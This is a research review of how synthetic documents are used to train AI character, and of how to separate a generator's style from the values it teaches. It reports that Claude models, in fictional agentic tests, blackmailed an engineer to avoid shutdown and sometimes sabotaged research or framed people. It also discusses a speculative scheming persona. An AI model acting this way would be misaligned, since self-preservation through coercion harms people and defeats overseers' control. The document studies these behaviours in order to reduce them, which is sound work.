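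## Documents written by an AI to teach an AI its character

AI companies now use synthetic documents to shape their assistants' character. The generator is usually an assistant too, so its manner can easily be mistaken for the character the company wants. A result is therefore useful evidence that the documents taught that character only if a pleasant manner alone could not produce it.

### Constitution documents and stories for Claude

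*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such documents to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In some fictional test scenarios, a model working as an autonomous agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him to prevent this, and sometimes it did. The researchers think that safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared the model for this setting, so it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, much of it from science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

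To change those expectations, they trained students on synthetic text before a short round of general chat training. Some of it was fiction about AI characters who act well. The rest consisted of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Claude wrote these documents through a pipeline much like the one for X100, first splitting about a hundred document types into several thousand subtypes.

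An early experiment significantly reduced misbehaviour using only 14 million tokens of stories, none of them specifically about blackmail. A base model, one without chat training, wrote the stories. The prompt said that Claude was the author, which may have led the model to imitate Claude, although a base model's prose might otherwise have fewer assistant habits.

Larger corpora had larger effects. A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With an emphasis on stories, it fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. These stories cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological theme matters,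 because any stories about a kind, ethical AI might have worked.

The pipeline's rules against generator artifacts required Claude to vary the tone, leave experts unnamed and avoid the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. The list doesn't include Elena, Rodriguez or Vasquez, and a generator barred from its most common names may switch to its next most common ones. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with a corpus written without these rules, so the rules' effect on the student is unknown.

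Other instructions strengthen Claude's manner instead of removing it. In the rewriting prompt, the researchers ask for documents that "read as if they've been written by a model that has internalized the constitution". The generator's voice in this corpus is part of the character they wanted the student to learn, so a style ablation would remove some of that character.

### Results that separate values from manner

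In the first story experiment, the baseline was trained without the stories, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their content from that of their style. Blackmail kept falling as the corpus grew to about 350 million tokens, but a larger corpus contains more of both the constitution and Claude's prose, so this trend can't separate their effects either.

Students that recalled the constitution's contents better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that students internalised the constitution, but it has the same problem. The students had trained on different amounts of text, so greater exposure to Claude's style could explain some of the correlation.

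An experiment with chat transcripts is more informative because Claude wrote the text in every condition. In the transcripts, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 first answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote its answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on three million tokens of the rewritten advice reduced this rate to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%.

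The unrewritten answers were presumably fluent and considerate too, since Claude wrote them under an instruction to act well. Training on them changed little, which is good evidence that Claude's ordinary manner is not enough. But the rewrite may have changed the tone as well as the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning alone made the difference.

A related test held both the author and the action constant. The researchers collected transcripts in which Claude resisted a temptation much like those in the evaluation. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under an extra instruction, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removed the instruction before training. These responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about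 3%. The results were similar when the datasets had 8,000 transcripts each.

If the student had learned only to decline temptations, or only to sound like Claude, it should have done about equally well with either set. The hidden instruction leaves open another possibility, because the generator and student were closely related models and traits can pass covertly between models with a shared base.

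Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with chats that had nearly the same content. For each document, Claude wrote a user's question that the document could answer, then lightly rephrased the document as the assistant's reply. Students trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer claims about it than students trained on chats. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions.

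If assistant framing were responsible for the learning, text in the assistant's own turn should have worked better. But the comparison tested recall, which measures knowledge, and didn't cover blackmail. The result also differs somewhat from that of Slocum and colleagues, who found that training on both sides of a chat planted false facts about as well as training on documents.

The character's name also affects behavior. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. The model still misbehaved often in both cases. After training on constitution documents, students also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. An assistant manner should appear under either wording, so the gap suggests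 students learned claims about Claude without fully applying them to themselves. The documents may contribute to the gap because the rewriting prompt requires them to describe Claude from the outside.

There is less evidence on whether variety helps. Blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with open-ended discussions of the constitution, worked better than documents that simply described Claude or other AIs as following it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute some of this difference to varied formats, but the document types also differed in content. Their direct test of variety was in reinforcement learning, where adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts led to slightly faster improvement.

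### Good and bad AI behaviour in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a stronger control in *Alignment Pretraining*, planting good behaviour in some students and bad behaviour in others. They trained each student, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a later stage with higher-quality text.

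The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well and about 2,800 in which it acts badly. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. The remaining 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, had no documents.

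Some students trained on synthetic documents throughout, at about 1% of all tokens. Others trained on them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. Another student trained on no synthetic documents, and a blocklist removed about 9% of its web documents to filter out most text about AI. The table shows how often each student chose the bad action. The last two columns show the rates after post-training on general chat and safety data.

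| Change to the training data | Questions with documents | Held-out questions | Questions with documents, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
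| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

The filtered student's training data contained none of the synthetic documents, so a generator's prose can't explain its result. Web text about AI therefore seems to affect how a model expects an AI to act. The blocklist was broad, though, and removed neutral technical writing along with stories of evil machines. Each run cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues trained only one student per condition. The four-point difference that remained after post-training could be chance variation between runs.

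### What the comparison cancels

The documents about good and bad behaviour came from the same prompt, with only the chosen action swapped. Each document had to explain how the AI's "preferences and propensities" affected its decision, and several of the printed samples repeat that phrase from the prompt. The phrase should be common in both sets, along with the generators' headings, sentence rhythms and explanatory tone. Comparing the two student models, one trained on each set, removes the effect of anything the sets share.

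Suppose that the effects simply add. Let s be the effect of everything the two sets share, and let g and b be the effects of the good and bad behaviour. Then

good − baseline = s + g

bad − baseline = s + b

bad − good = b − g

The gap between the two document sets is 41.6 points (50.8 − 9.2) for students that had the documents throughout. For students that had them only at the end, it is 72.6 points, and 67.3 on the held-out questions. A style common to both sets can't produce these gaps, so the students learned something from what the AI in the documents did.

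The comparison does not measure s, the effect the documents have on the rate of bad choices regardless of how the AI in them behaves. Relative to the baseline, good documents throughout training lowered that rate by 35.5 points and bad ones raised it by 6.1. If s is zero, good examples have nearly six times the effect of bad ones. If good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects, s is about −15 points. The finding that good examples have a stronger effect than bad ones therefore depends on the unknown value of s.

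After post-training, even the student trained on bad behaviour throughout did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to remove. A benefit from the generators' style could also explain this result. When the bad documents appeared only at the end, the student stayed worse than the baseline, but it had trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text. We could estimate s by adding a third set of documents in which the same generators describe AI systems making morally neutral choices.

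Some of the style doesn't cancel either, because generators write differently about good and bad conduct. Two of the printed samples of good behaviour, a news article and a lecture transcript, begin their list of the AI's traits with "safety-first orientation". Generators are unlikely to use that phrase for an AI that deceives its developers, so its effect would count towards g. A difference in style would also remain if the two sets used different proportions of each generator. The main text lists six generators (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and four open-weight models), while an appendix names only GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

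### Stated values or familiar wording

The students answered with a single letter, so a polished manner couldn't improve their scores directly, but the wording of the options might. In the printed examples, many good options concede a cost with "even though" or "accepting that", while many bad ones offer an excuse that begins with "since". A student could do well by preferring the option that accepts a cost, and an obedient AI in the documents would tend to reason the same way. The held-out questions don't rule this out, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them too. A simple check would be to reword the options so that good and bad ones use the same constructions.

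The desired answers are also easy to recognise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues rightly present this as validation of the questions, but it also means that a model can score almost perfectly in either direction without holding the values being tested.

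Other results suggest that the documents taught something fairly specific. The original students hardly differed in their scores on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. One might expect these scores to differ more if the documents had mainly taught the manner of a helpful assistant, though a multiple-choice questionnaire is a crude measure of manner.

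Fiction about friendly AI also had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Machine-written text about a pleasant AI was evidently not enough to produce the same effect in these student models. Tice and colleagues suggest that the dilemma documents may have worked better because they resemble the test questions, or because many of the tokens in the stories describe plot and scenery.

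This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's success using 14 million tokens of stories. Anthropic's student models were far more capable, its tests were different, and its stories followed a detailed constitution, so comparing the two results can't show what makes a story effective.

The good documents also did not protect students from later fine-tuning on harmful data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. Ordinary fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions, however, left the differences between students largely intact.

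### Rival characters as controls

Chat models have strong habits when writing about misconduct, so their documents about good and bad behaviour may differ in tone as well as content. Contrasting two acceptable characters would avoid this problem, because the models can describe two sets of respectable values in much the same tone.

*Model Spec Midtraining* comes closer to such a comparison. Li and colleagues trained models on documents about different specifications of how the models should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models generalised to different values. The documents could give different reasons for the same behaviours, and Li and colleagues report that the values a model adopted depended on those reasons. If the same generator wrote both sets of documents, a fluent assistant manner can't explain the difference, because both models were equally exposed to it.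 The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment, but the reduction alone doesn't show whether the documents' style or content caused it.

*Open Character Training* (2025) applied one procedure to 11 personas on each of three small chat models. People wrote a constitution for each persona, but the training text included preference pairs and introspection generated by models. For any one persona, the other ten serve as a control. A habit that appears in all 11 personas probably comes from the procedure or the original model, while a trait that appears in only one is more likely to come from its constitution.

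### Whether models will distrust fabricated documents

A recognisable style might cause another problem if future models can tell which of their training documents an AI company fabricated. An online post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that such documents could teach a model to distrust its makers. The post describes this argument as speculative but the mechanism as plausible.

These documents are artificial, and nothing else in the training data refers to them. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, so they could learn to recognise the documents. Work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues on source reliability suggests that models could also learn to treat them differently from real ones. A capable model that reasons about its own training might then conclude that its makers had given it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it.

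Fiction already has a character who fits that situation, the child who rebels after discovering that controlling parents have lied. The author fears that a model might adopt this persona and become prone to scheming. The effect could be hard to notice because the same training would work well on less capable models.

A reply on the same page points out that there is no empirical evidence for this. It also argues that a model with a good starting character is less likely to resent its training than a neutral model is to resent later attempts to change it. Developers needn't deceive the model, because they can openly label the documents as synthetic stories meant to provide a good starting point. The reply also cites Slocum and colleagues, who found that the credibility of a document's source made little difference to belief.

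The author agrees that labelling takes little effort and is worth doing, but doubts that the finding on credibility carries over. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million synthetic tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. In the smaller experiment, planted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were brittle. More capable models, with a more coherent picture of the world, might represent documents about well-behaved AI in the same way as those beliefs. A distrustful persona formed in pretraining might then survive later training, as the good behaviour largely did.

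The difference in scale is smaller than those figures suggest. The 11 billion tokens cover both good and bad behaviour, and no student trained on more than about 5.5 billion of them. For the students that trained on synthetic text throughout, it made up only about 1% of the data, compared with half in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments. Nobody knows whether a model's ability to recognise such text depends on the total amount of it or its share of the training data.

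Another commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a model could react this way only if it understood its situation during pretraining, or later recalled individual documents in detail and reasoned about them. By then, the commenter says, the model would have trained on synthetic text for many other purposes and would have no obvious reason to single out the documents about good behaviour. The author answers that the model might form different representations of real and synthetic documents during pretraining and use them once post-training has given it a personality. The author also thinks the documents about good behaviour would stand out because they make claims about the world, whereas synthetic exercises for improving a skill do not.

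Existing experiments don't settle whether presenting invented documents as fact affects a model's later honesty towards its developers. Llama came to believe planted facts from documents it rated as highly synthetic, but none of the tests measured its attitude to its developers. Anthropic's stories were openly fictional and still improved behaviour, so the benefit doesn't seem to require presenting fiction as fact. A direct test would train models on labelled and unlabelled versions of the same documents, tell each model how its training data was made, and compare their later honesty towards developers.

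The second commenter also raises the option of giving more weight to real documents that are likely to make a model cooperative, though there may not be enough of them. A developer using these documents would have nothing to disguise, and a generator's manner could not be the source of any improvement in the student's character.

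## How the experiments differ, and a design that separates character from generator

The experiments so far differ in which of the three mistakes from the first section they can rule out, as the table below shows. The mistakes are crediting the character with an effect of the generator's style ("style as character"), missing a character because the test lacked its cue ("hidden character"), and treating a trace of the corpus as the cause of behaviour ("trace as mechanism").

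| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Mistakes it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, two copies of Qwen | Model that wrote the training responses | Prompts and student | None, since they measured no character |
| Berglund and colleagues, German reviews | Descriptions of Pangolin present or absent | ChatGPT as paraphraser, reward | Style as character |
| Betley and colleagues, bird names | Archaic or modern names | Questions, format, length | Style as character |
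| Donnelly and colleagues, X100 | What the system prompt told the student | Student | Hidden character, trace as mechanism |
| Dubiński and colleagues, harmful and harmless data mixed | Cue in the test question | Student | Hidden character, for the cues they tried |
| Dubiński and colleagues, false trivia | GPT-4.1 or Qwen as author | Questions and instruction | None |
| Slocum and colleagues, edited documents | Consistency, realism, variety and other features | Planted fact, Claude models as writers | None |
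| Slocum and colleagues, probes | Planted true facts present or absent | Document pipeline | Trace as mechanism, in part |
| Brzozowski and colleagues, recovered texts | Planted fact | Much of the document pipeline | None |
| Vetter and colleagues, web documents | Selected or random documents, human or model-written text | Students, chat format | Style as character, for model-written text |
| Gisler and colleagues, paraphrases | Animal preference in the paraphraser's prompt | Paraphraser, source sentences | Style as character |
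| Kutasov and colleagues, advice and resisted temptations | Reasoning in the responses | Claude as author | Style as character, in part |
| Tice and colleagues, AI conduct | Good or bad choice by the AI | Prompt and generators | Style as character, for the gap between good and bad |

Most of the experiments vary either the character or the author of the training text and hold the other fixed. Vetter and colleagues come closest to varying both independently, because they used human-written and model-written training sets from both selected and random web documents. But the form of the text changed along with its author, and many of the students trained on the human-written sets were incoherent. Donnelly and colleagues also reduce the risk of mistaking style for character, because they planted an arbitrary sign.

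### Crossing the character with the author

Researchers can separate the two causes by varying the character and the author independently. Suppose they want to plant caution, measured as the share of answers to everyday questions that warn of a risk. Generator A, generator B and a group of people each write two corpora. The target corpus describes a cautious assistant. The neutral corpus describes the same company and assistant in the same types of document, but replaces the facts about caution with facts about, say, the company's offices. The researchers then train copies of one student model, each on a single corpus, with the same settings.

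The results below are invented. Before training, the student warns of a risk in 10% of its answers.

| Author | After the target corpus | After the neutral corpus | Effect of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| Generator B | 30% | 14% | 16 points |
| People | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

The usual experiment has only A's target corpus and the untrained student, so its authors would report that the character raised caution by 30 points. The neutral corpus splits that figure in two:

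40 − 10 = (40 − 28) + (28 − 10) = 12 + 18

The character accounts for 12 points. The other 18 appear without it and include the effects of A's style, the document formats and fine-tuning on documents in general. Neutral documents written by people had the same formats and raised caution by only 2 points, so most of the 18 must depend on who wrote the text.

The usual comparison would also rank the two generators wrongly. It gives A an effect of 30 points and B an effect of 20, yet B's documents convey more of the planted character.

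### Interaction between character and author

An interaction means that the effect of the character depends on who wrote about it. If R(c, a) is the trait rate after training on character c by author a, the interaction between the character and the two generators is

[R(target, B) − R(neutral, B)] − [R(target, A) − R(neutral, A)] = 16 − 12 = 4 points

Between A and people it is zero, because A's authorship adds 16 points to both the target and the neutral result.

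An interaction of 4 points could arise because B explains the character more clearly, or because A's own caution has already produced some of the behaviour that the target documents would otherwise have taught. Reading the documents may help to decide between these explanations, for example by counting how many give the assistant's reasons for being careful.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. The character multiplies the odds of a warning (the rate divided by one minus the rate) by about 1.7 for A, 2.6 for B and 2.3 for people. The effects for A and people therefore differ in odds, although they were equal in points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and be suspicious of an interaction that appears on only one scale.

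A large interaction would mean that the character has no single effect. If a model learned bluntness from documents written by people but not from those written by a very polite generator, an average over the authors would describe none of them. In the invented example, the effects all lie between 12 and 16 points, so their average of about 13 is a fair summary.

### Corpora and seeds as the units of replication

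A student can answer a thousand questions in minutes, so it is easy to estimate one student's behavior with a small error bar. That error bar doesn't show whether another student, trained on another corpus by the same author, would behave the same way.

The corpus and the training seed are the two most important sources of variation. Two runs of the same pipeline may produce corpora that repeat different invented experts or anecdotes. The seed alone made a large difference to how often Dubiński and colleagues' students adopted the Hitler persona.

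Let C be the number of independent corpora for one cell of the design, S the number of seeds per corpus and Q the number of answers per student. If p is the trait rate, the variance of the cell's average is roughly

σ²_corpus / C + σ²_seed / (C · S) + p(1 − p) / (C · S · Q)

Asking more questions shrinks only the last term. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points between corpora by one author and 4 points between seeds (again, invented figures), and each student gives 1,000 answers. The standard error of A's 12-point character effect is then as follows.

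| Students per cell | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One corpus, one seed | 9.3 points |
| One corpus, ten seeds | 7.3 points |
| Five corpora, two seeds each | 3.7 points |
| Ten corpora, one seed each | 2.9 points |

Treating the answers as the only source of random variation would give an error of 2.1 points in the first row and make the effect look overwhelming, even though one student per cell is hardly enough to distinguish it from zero. Training ten students spread over several corpora helps much more than training with ten seeds on one corpus.

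A new corpus has to come from a fresh run of the whole pipeline, starting from the list of facts, because two random halves of one corpus would share its recurring names. A new human corpus should come from different writers. Even then, the results apply only to generators A and B, since two generators are a poor sample of the models researchers might use.

Comparisons that share a student also need care. Mukherjee and colleagues drew 1,450 comparisons between students from only 296 pairs of training runs, and they warn that comparisons from the same pair are not independent replicates. They also used a single training seed.

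### Comparing students that have learned equally well

One author's prose may be easier for the student model to learn from. If A's is, a student trained on A's documents may learn more caution from the same number of them, and then show more caution everywhere. Someone could mistake this for a difference in how the character generalises.

Mukherjee and colleagues converted a trait's rates on the training subject and elsewhere with Φ⁻¹, then fitted a straight line to them. An example with invented values shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the line has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6, and Φ converts its values back into rates. A student that shows the trait in 50% of answers on the training subject would show it in Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of answers on another subject. A student with a rate of 80% would show it in Φ(−0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84), or 50%. The second student's rate on the new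 subject is 19 points higher, even though both students follow the same line.

To compare two authors, researchers can train several students per corpus with different learning rates, or test each student at several points in training, and then plot how far the trait spreads against how much the student has learned. If both authors' students fall on the same line, the author affects how much the student learns. If they fall on different lines, the author affects how far the trait spreads for a given amount of learning.

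Training choices can change how often students give unsafe answers on other subjects, even when their rates on the training subject match. Mukherjee and colleagues trained some students by updating only the first three layers and others by updating only the last three. They paired students whose rates of unsafe answers on the training subject were within two points, and chose the pairs before looking at other subjects. In pairs where both students gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the training subject, the student trained on the last three layers had a lower rate on other subjects, by a median of 28 points. Across all pairs, the median difference was only about 2 points, partly because many of the matched students had learned little. A comparison between authors therefore needs students that have learned the character well.

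It also needs its own line, because when Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict a fifth, the typical error was about 10 points, nearly as large as the character effects in the invented example. They varied models and training settings but never the text's author, so nobody knows whether corpora by different authors share a line.

Matching removes any effect that an author has by making the character easier to learn. This is a real effect that a developer choosing a generator would want to know about, so researchers should report both the plain comparison and the matched one. The neutral corpora don't teach the character, so they can't be matched this way. Each neutral student should instead have the same training settings as its target counterpart.

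The grader can distort these comparisons too. When Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same 547,156 answers with two sets of instructions, 25.4% were rated unsafe under one set and 4.3% under the other. A strict grader is harmless if it is equally strict with every student, but one that mistakes a polished tone for caution will create a spurious effect of the author. People who don't know which student wrote which answer should therefore check a sample from every cell.

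### Varied prompts

The easiest way to dilute a generator's style is to ask it for many styles. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this on a simpler task, in which a classifier identifies what a user wants from a chatbot. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training dialogues from prompts that varied the topic (such as the destination or the number of travellers), the user's writing style (such as formal, terse or full of slang), both, or neither. The table shows accuracy on messages from real users of a trip-planning service.

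| What the prompts varied | Small Llama classifier | DistilRoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Style | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | 72.2% | 67.1% |

Varying the style helped both classifiers, while varying only the topic helped one and hurt the other. The document types and ideas in synthetic document finetuning mostly vary a document's topic and form. This result suggests that they may leave the documents too uniform in style, which matters more, though classifying requests is very different from learning a character.

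In another test, they trained a classifier on synthetic text for every class, then replaced the synthetic text with human messages for all but two classes. The average F1 score on those two classes fell from 0.84 to 0.38, although their training text was still synthetic. The generator's style probably now marked those two classes, so the classifier could rely on style and neglect meaning. Similarly, when a synthetic corpus about X100 is mixed with ordinary web pages, the generator's style marks the documents about X100. Adding neutral documents by the same generator would make that style a weaker signal.

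However, GPT-4.1 mini wrote all of these styles, and its imitation of slang may contain patterns specific to that model. Researchers should vary the prompts in every cell of the design but still count each generator as one author.

### Second generators and mixtures of generators

A second generator brings its own artifacts, and it may share some with the first. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) offers evidence from language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It reports on classifiers that looked for telltale wording in datasets from three language models. Each classifier did best on data from the model whose data it was trained on, but it also did much better on the other models' data than on human-written data. The word "There" predicted one of the answers in the models' datasets but not in the human one, possibly because the models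 had copied it from examples in their prompt. Two generators may therefore agree because of a shared tendency or a shared prompt. Using differently worded prompts for each generator would at least reduce the risk from a shared prompt.

Generators also differ in competence. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) crossed two generators with two ways of writing, in a design similar to the one here. GPT-4 Turbo or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 265 articles and short books, either discussing how the people, places and ideas in a text relate to one another or rephrasing the text. Yang then trained Llama 3 8B on the results and asked it questions about the originals without showing it the texts.

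With the first method, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The weaker generator lowered the whole curve but left its slope about the same, whereas changing the method changed the slope. For knowledge, how a corpus is organised may affect how quickly accuracy improves with more text, while the generator mainly affects the overall level of accuracy. Character could be different, because a model can learn caution from a generator's tone, whereas it can't learn the plot of a short story that way.

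Combining several generators in one corpus makes any one model's habits rarer. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions from one model, from four models or from people. The Llama models trained on the mixture predicted human text better than those trained on one model's answers, and they favoured Llama's own summaries slightly less when judging news summaries. On a scale where zero means no preference, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after one model's answers, 0.159 after the mixture and −0.013 after human answers.

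The single source was always a Llama model, however, so comparing one source with four also compares familiar text with less familiar text. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of mixing different kinds of answer. A cleaner test would train students on each of the four generators separately and compare their average with the mixture. A mixture is a sensible way to make the final corpus in a planted-character experiment, but it can't show what any one generator contributed.

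### Human-written and rewritten text

Human-written text differs from a generator's in much more than style. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the models' answers were about three times as long as people's, and human answers were far less predictable to the student, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token. For the smaller Llama student, median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size and 7.04 on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt also found that students trained on human answers tended to write lower-quality responses to harmful requests.

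In the crossed design, the human-written neutral corpus is the right baseline for the human-written target corpus, because both are equally unpredictable. The difference between human-written and generated corpora remains hard to interpret, since it combines style with length, quality and predictability. Having people and the generator write from the same list of facts and to the same lengths would remove some of this confounding, and researchers should report the perplexity of every corpus.

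The human corpora will be small, which is a practical obstacle because the generators' corpora have to shrink to match. A corpus of 1,000 documents could be too small to instill a character, since Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least 2,000 before their student models started to treat a fact as true.

Style ablation by paraphrase is much cheaper than hiring writers, but it replaces the first model's style with the paraphraser's and can change the content. When Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a model to make synthetic messages more human-like, another language model judged that one version had changed what the user wanted in 7.41% of cases. Restyling messages afterwards was also generally less useful than asking for varied styles from the start.

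Researchers can separate these effects by adding a sham rewrite, in which generator A paraphrases its own documents under the same instructions as generator B. If B's paraphrases weaken the character and A's do not, the change in style is a plausible cause. If both weaken it equally, the rewriting probably lost content. The neutral corpus needs the same two rewrites.

### Checks before training, and the hypothesis-only baseline

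Before anyone trains a student, two checks can show whether an ablation worked. The first retrains an authorship classifier on the rewritten documents and tests it on documents from ideas it has not seen. If the classifier still identifies generator A, some of A's style has survived, though its failure to do so is weaker evidence that the style is gone. In the second, which checks content, a human or model reads one document at a time and marks which facts on a list of key facts the document states, implies or contradicts. The counts should be about the same before and after rewriting. If a model does the marking, it should come from a third developer so that no model grades its own text.

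The crossed design also assumes that A writes in roughly the same style whether or not the target character is present. That may be false. For example, generators may describe a well-behaved AI with stock phrases that they would never use for a dishonest one. An older method from natural language inference can test this assumption.

In that task, a classifier reads a premise, such as "A man is sleeping", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is awake", and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common answer. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) credits three papers from 2018, by Poliak and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues, and Tsuchiya, with showing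 that hypothesis-only classifiers beat that baseline on two widely used datasets. The hypotheses contained clues to their own labels, which researchers call annotation artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues then provided a harder test set with fewer such clues.

The people who wrote those hypotheses introduced the clues, so human authorship doesn't guarantee a corpus free of artifacts. If one group of people writes the target corpus and another writes the neutral one, the groups' writing habits may differ just as two generators' do, so each writer should contribute to both.

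For a planted character, the equivalent baseline is a classifier trained with the content removed. Researchers would delete every sentence that bears on caution, or on whatever the neutral corpus has in its place, and train the classifier to tell A's target documents from A's neutral ones using the remaining text. If it does no better than chance, the two corpora probably share a style. If it succeeds, the words it relies on most will help identify the difference, which might be a phrase, a preferred document type or an invented expert who appears only in the target corpus. The deletion has to be thorough, because a leftover hint of the character would let the classifier succeed even if the styles matched.

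### A cue-conflict test

The crossed design measures how much caution a student shows on ordinary questions, but not whether the author's style has become a trigger for the character. Testing that requires prompts whose style is associated with one character and whose content is associated with another.

Language inference again provides a useful example. Classifiers for that task often predict that a premise entails a hypothesis whenever the premise contains all of the hypothesis's words. The HANS test set includes cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) used HANS to test whether synthetic data strengthens the shortcut. They trained Llama 2 classifiers further on original examples, ordinary synthetic examples, or synthetic examples selected so that word overlap always coincided with entailment.

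Ordinary synthetic data didn't consistently make the classifiers worse on HANS, although original data usually helped more or harmed less. The shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the ordinary synthetic data than in the original. With the selected examples, accuracy on the conflicting cases fell towards zero. A planted-character corpus is more like the selected examples, because the generator's style and the character always occur together.

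A version for planted characters needs two of them. Generator A writes about X100, which marks tests with a section sign (§). Generator B writes about another company's invented model, which marks tests with a dagger (†). One student trains on both corpora. The test prompts then tell the student which model it is and that this is an evaluation, but they use the phrasing of the generator that wrote about the other model. For these prompts,

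content share = (answers with the named model's sign) / (answers with exactly one of the two signs)

A share near 1 means the student follows the name, and a share near 0 means it follows the style. Answers with neither sign need a separate count, since a conflict may make the student print neither. Prompts in which name and style agree show how often the student prints the right sign, and prompts written by people show what it does when neither generator's style is present.

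A and B should exchange characters in half of the training runs. Otherwise, if one sign were easier for the student to print, or one generator's prompts were easier to follow, the effect could be mistaken for a response to content or style. The exchange also guards against a prompt's style having its own meaning. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write passages in the style of AI researchers and of ordinary users, then paired them at random with programming questions. Models reported being in an evaluation 13 to 27 points more often after the researcher-style passages. GPT-5 wrote both sets, so a difference in generator can't explain the gap. But the researcher-style passages also had more technical vocabulary and citations, and the examples printed in the paper concern different subjects, so the comparison doesn't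 isolate style.

Zhang and Pavlick also used their selected examples to show that HANS could detect a strong shortcut if one existed. The test for planted characters needs a similar control. Researchers can shuffle the two models' names across the documents, so that only the style predicts the sign, and train a student on the result. If that student doesn't follow the style in the conflict prompts, the test is too weak to show that any other student ignores the style.

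### Directions inside the students

The same students can help distinguish the mechanism of a character from a trace of its corpus. For each author, researchers subtract the neutral student's average activations from the target student's on the same prompts. This gives a direction for the character and removes much of what the author's two corpora have in common. If the character has a consistent representation in the student, the directions from A, B and people should be similar. The difference between A's and B's neutral students gives a direction for authorship, which should be largely separate from the character directions.

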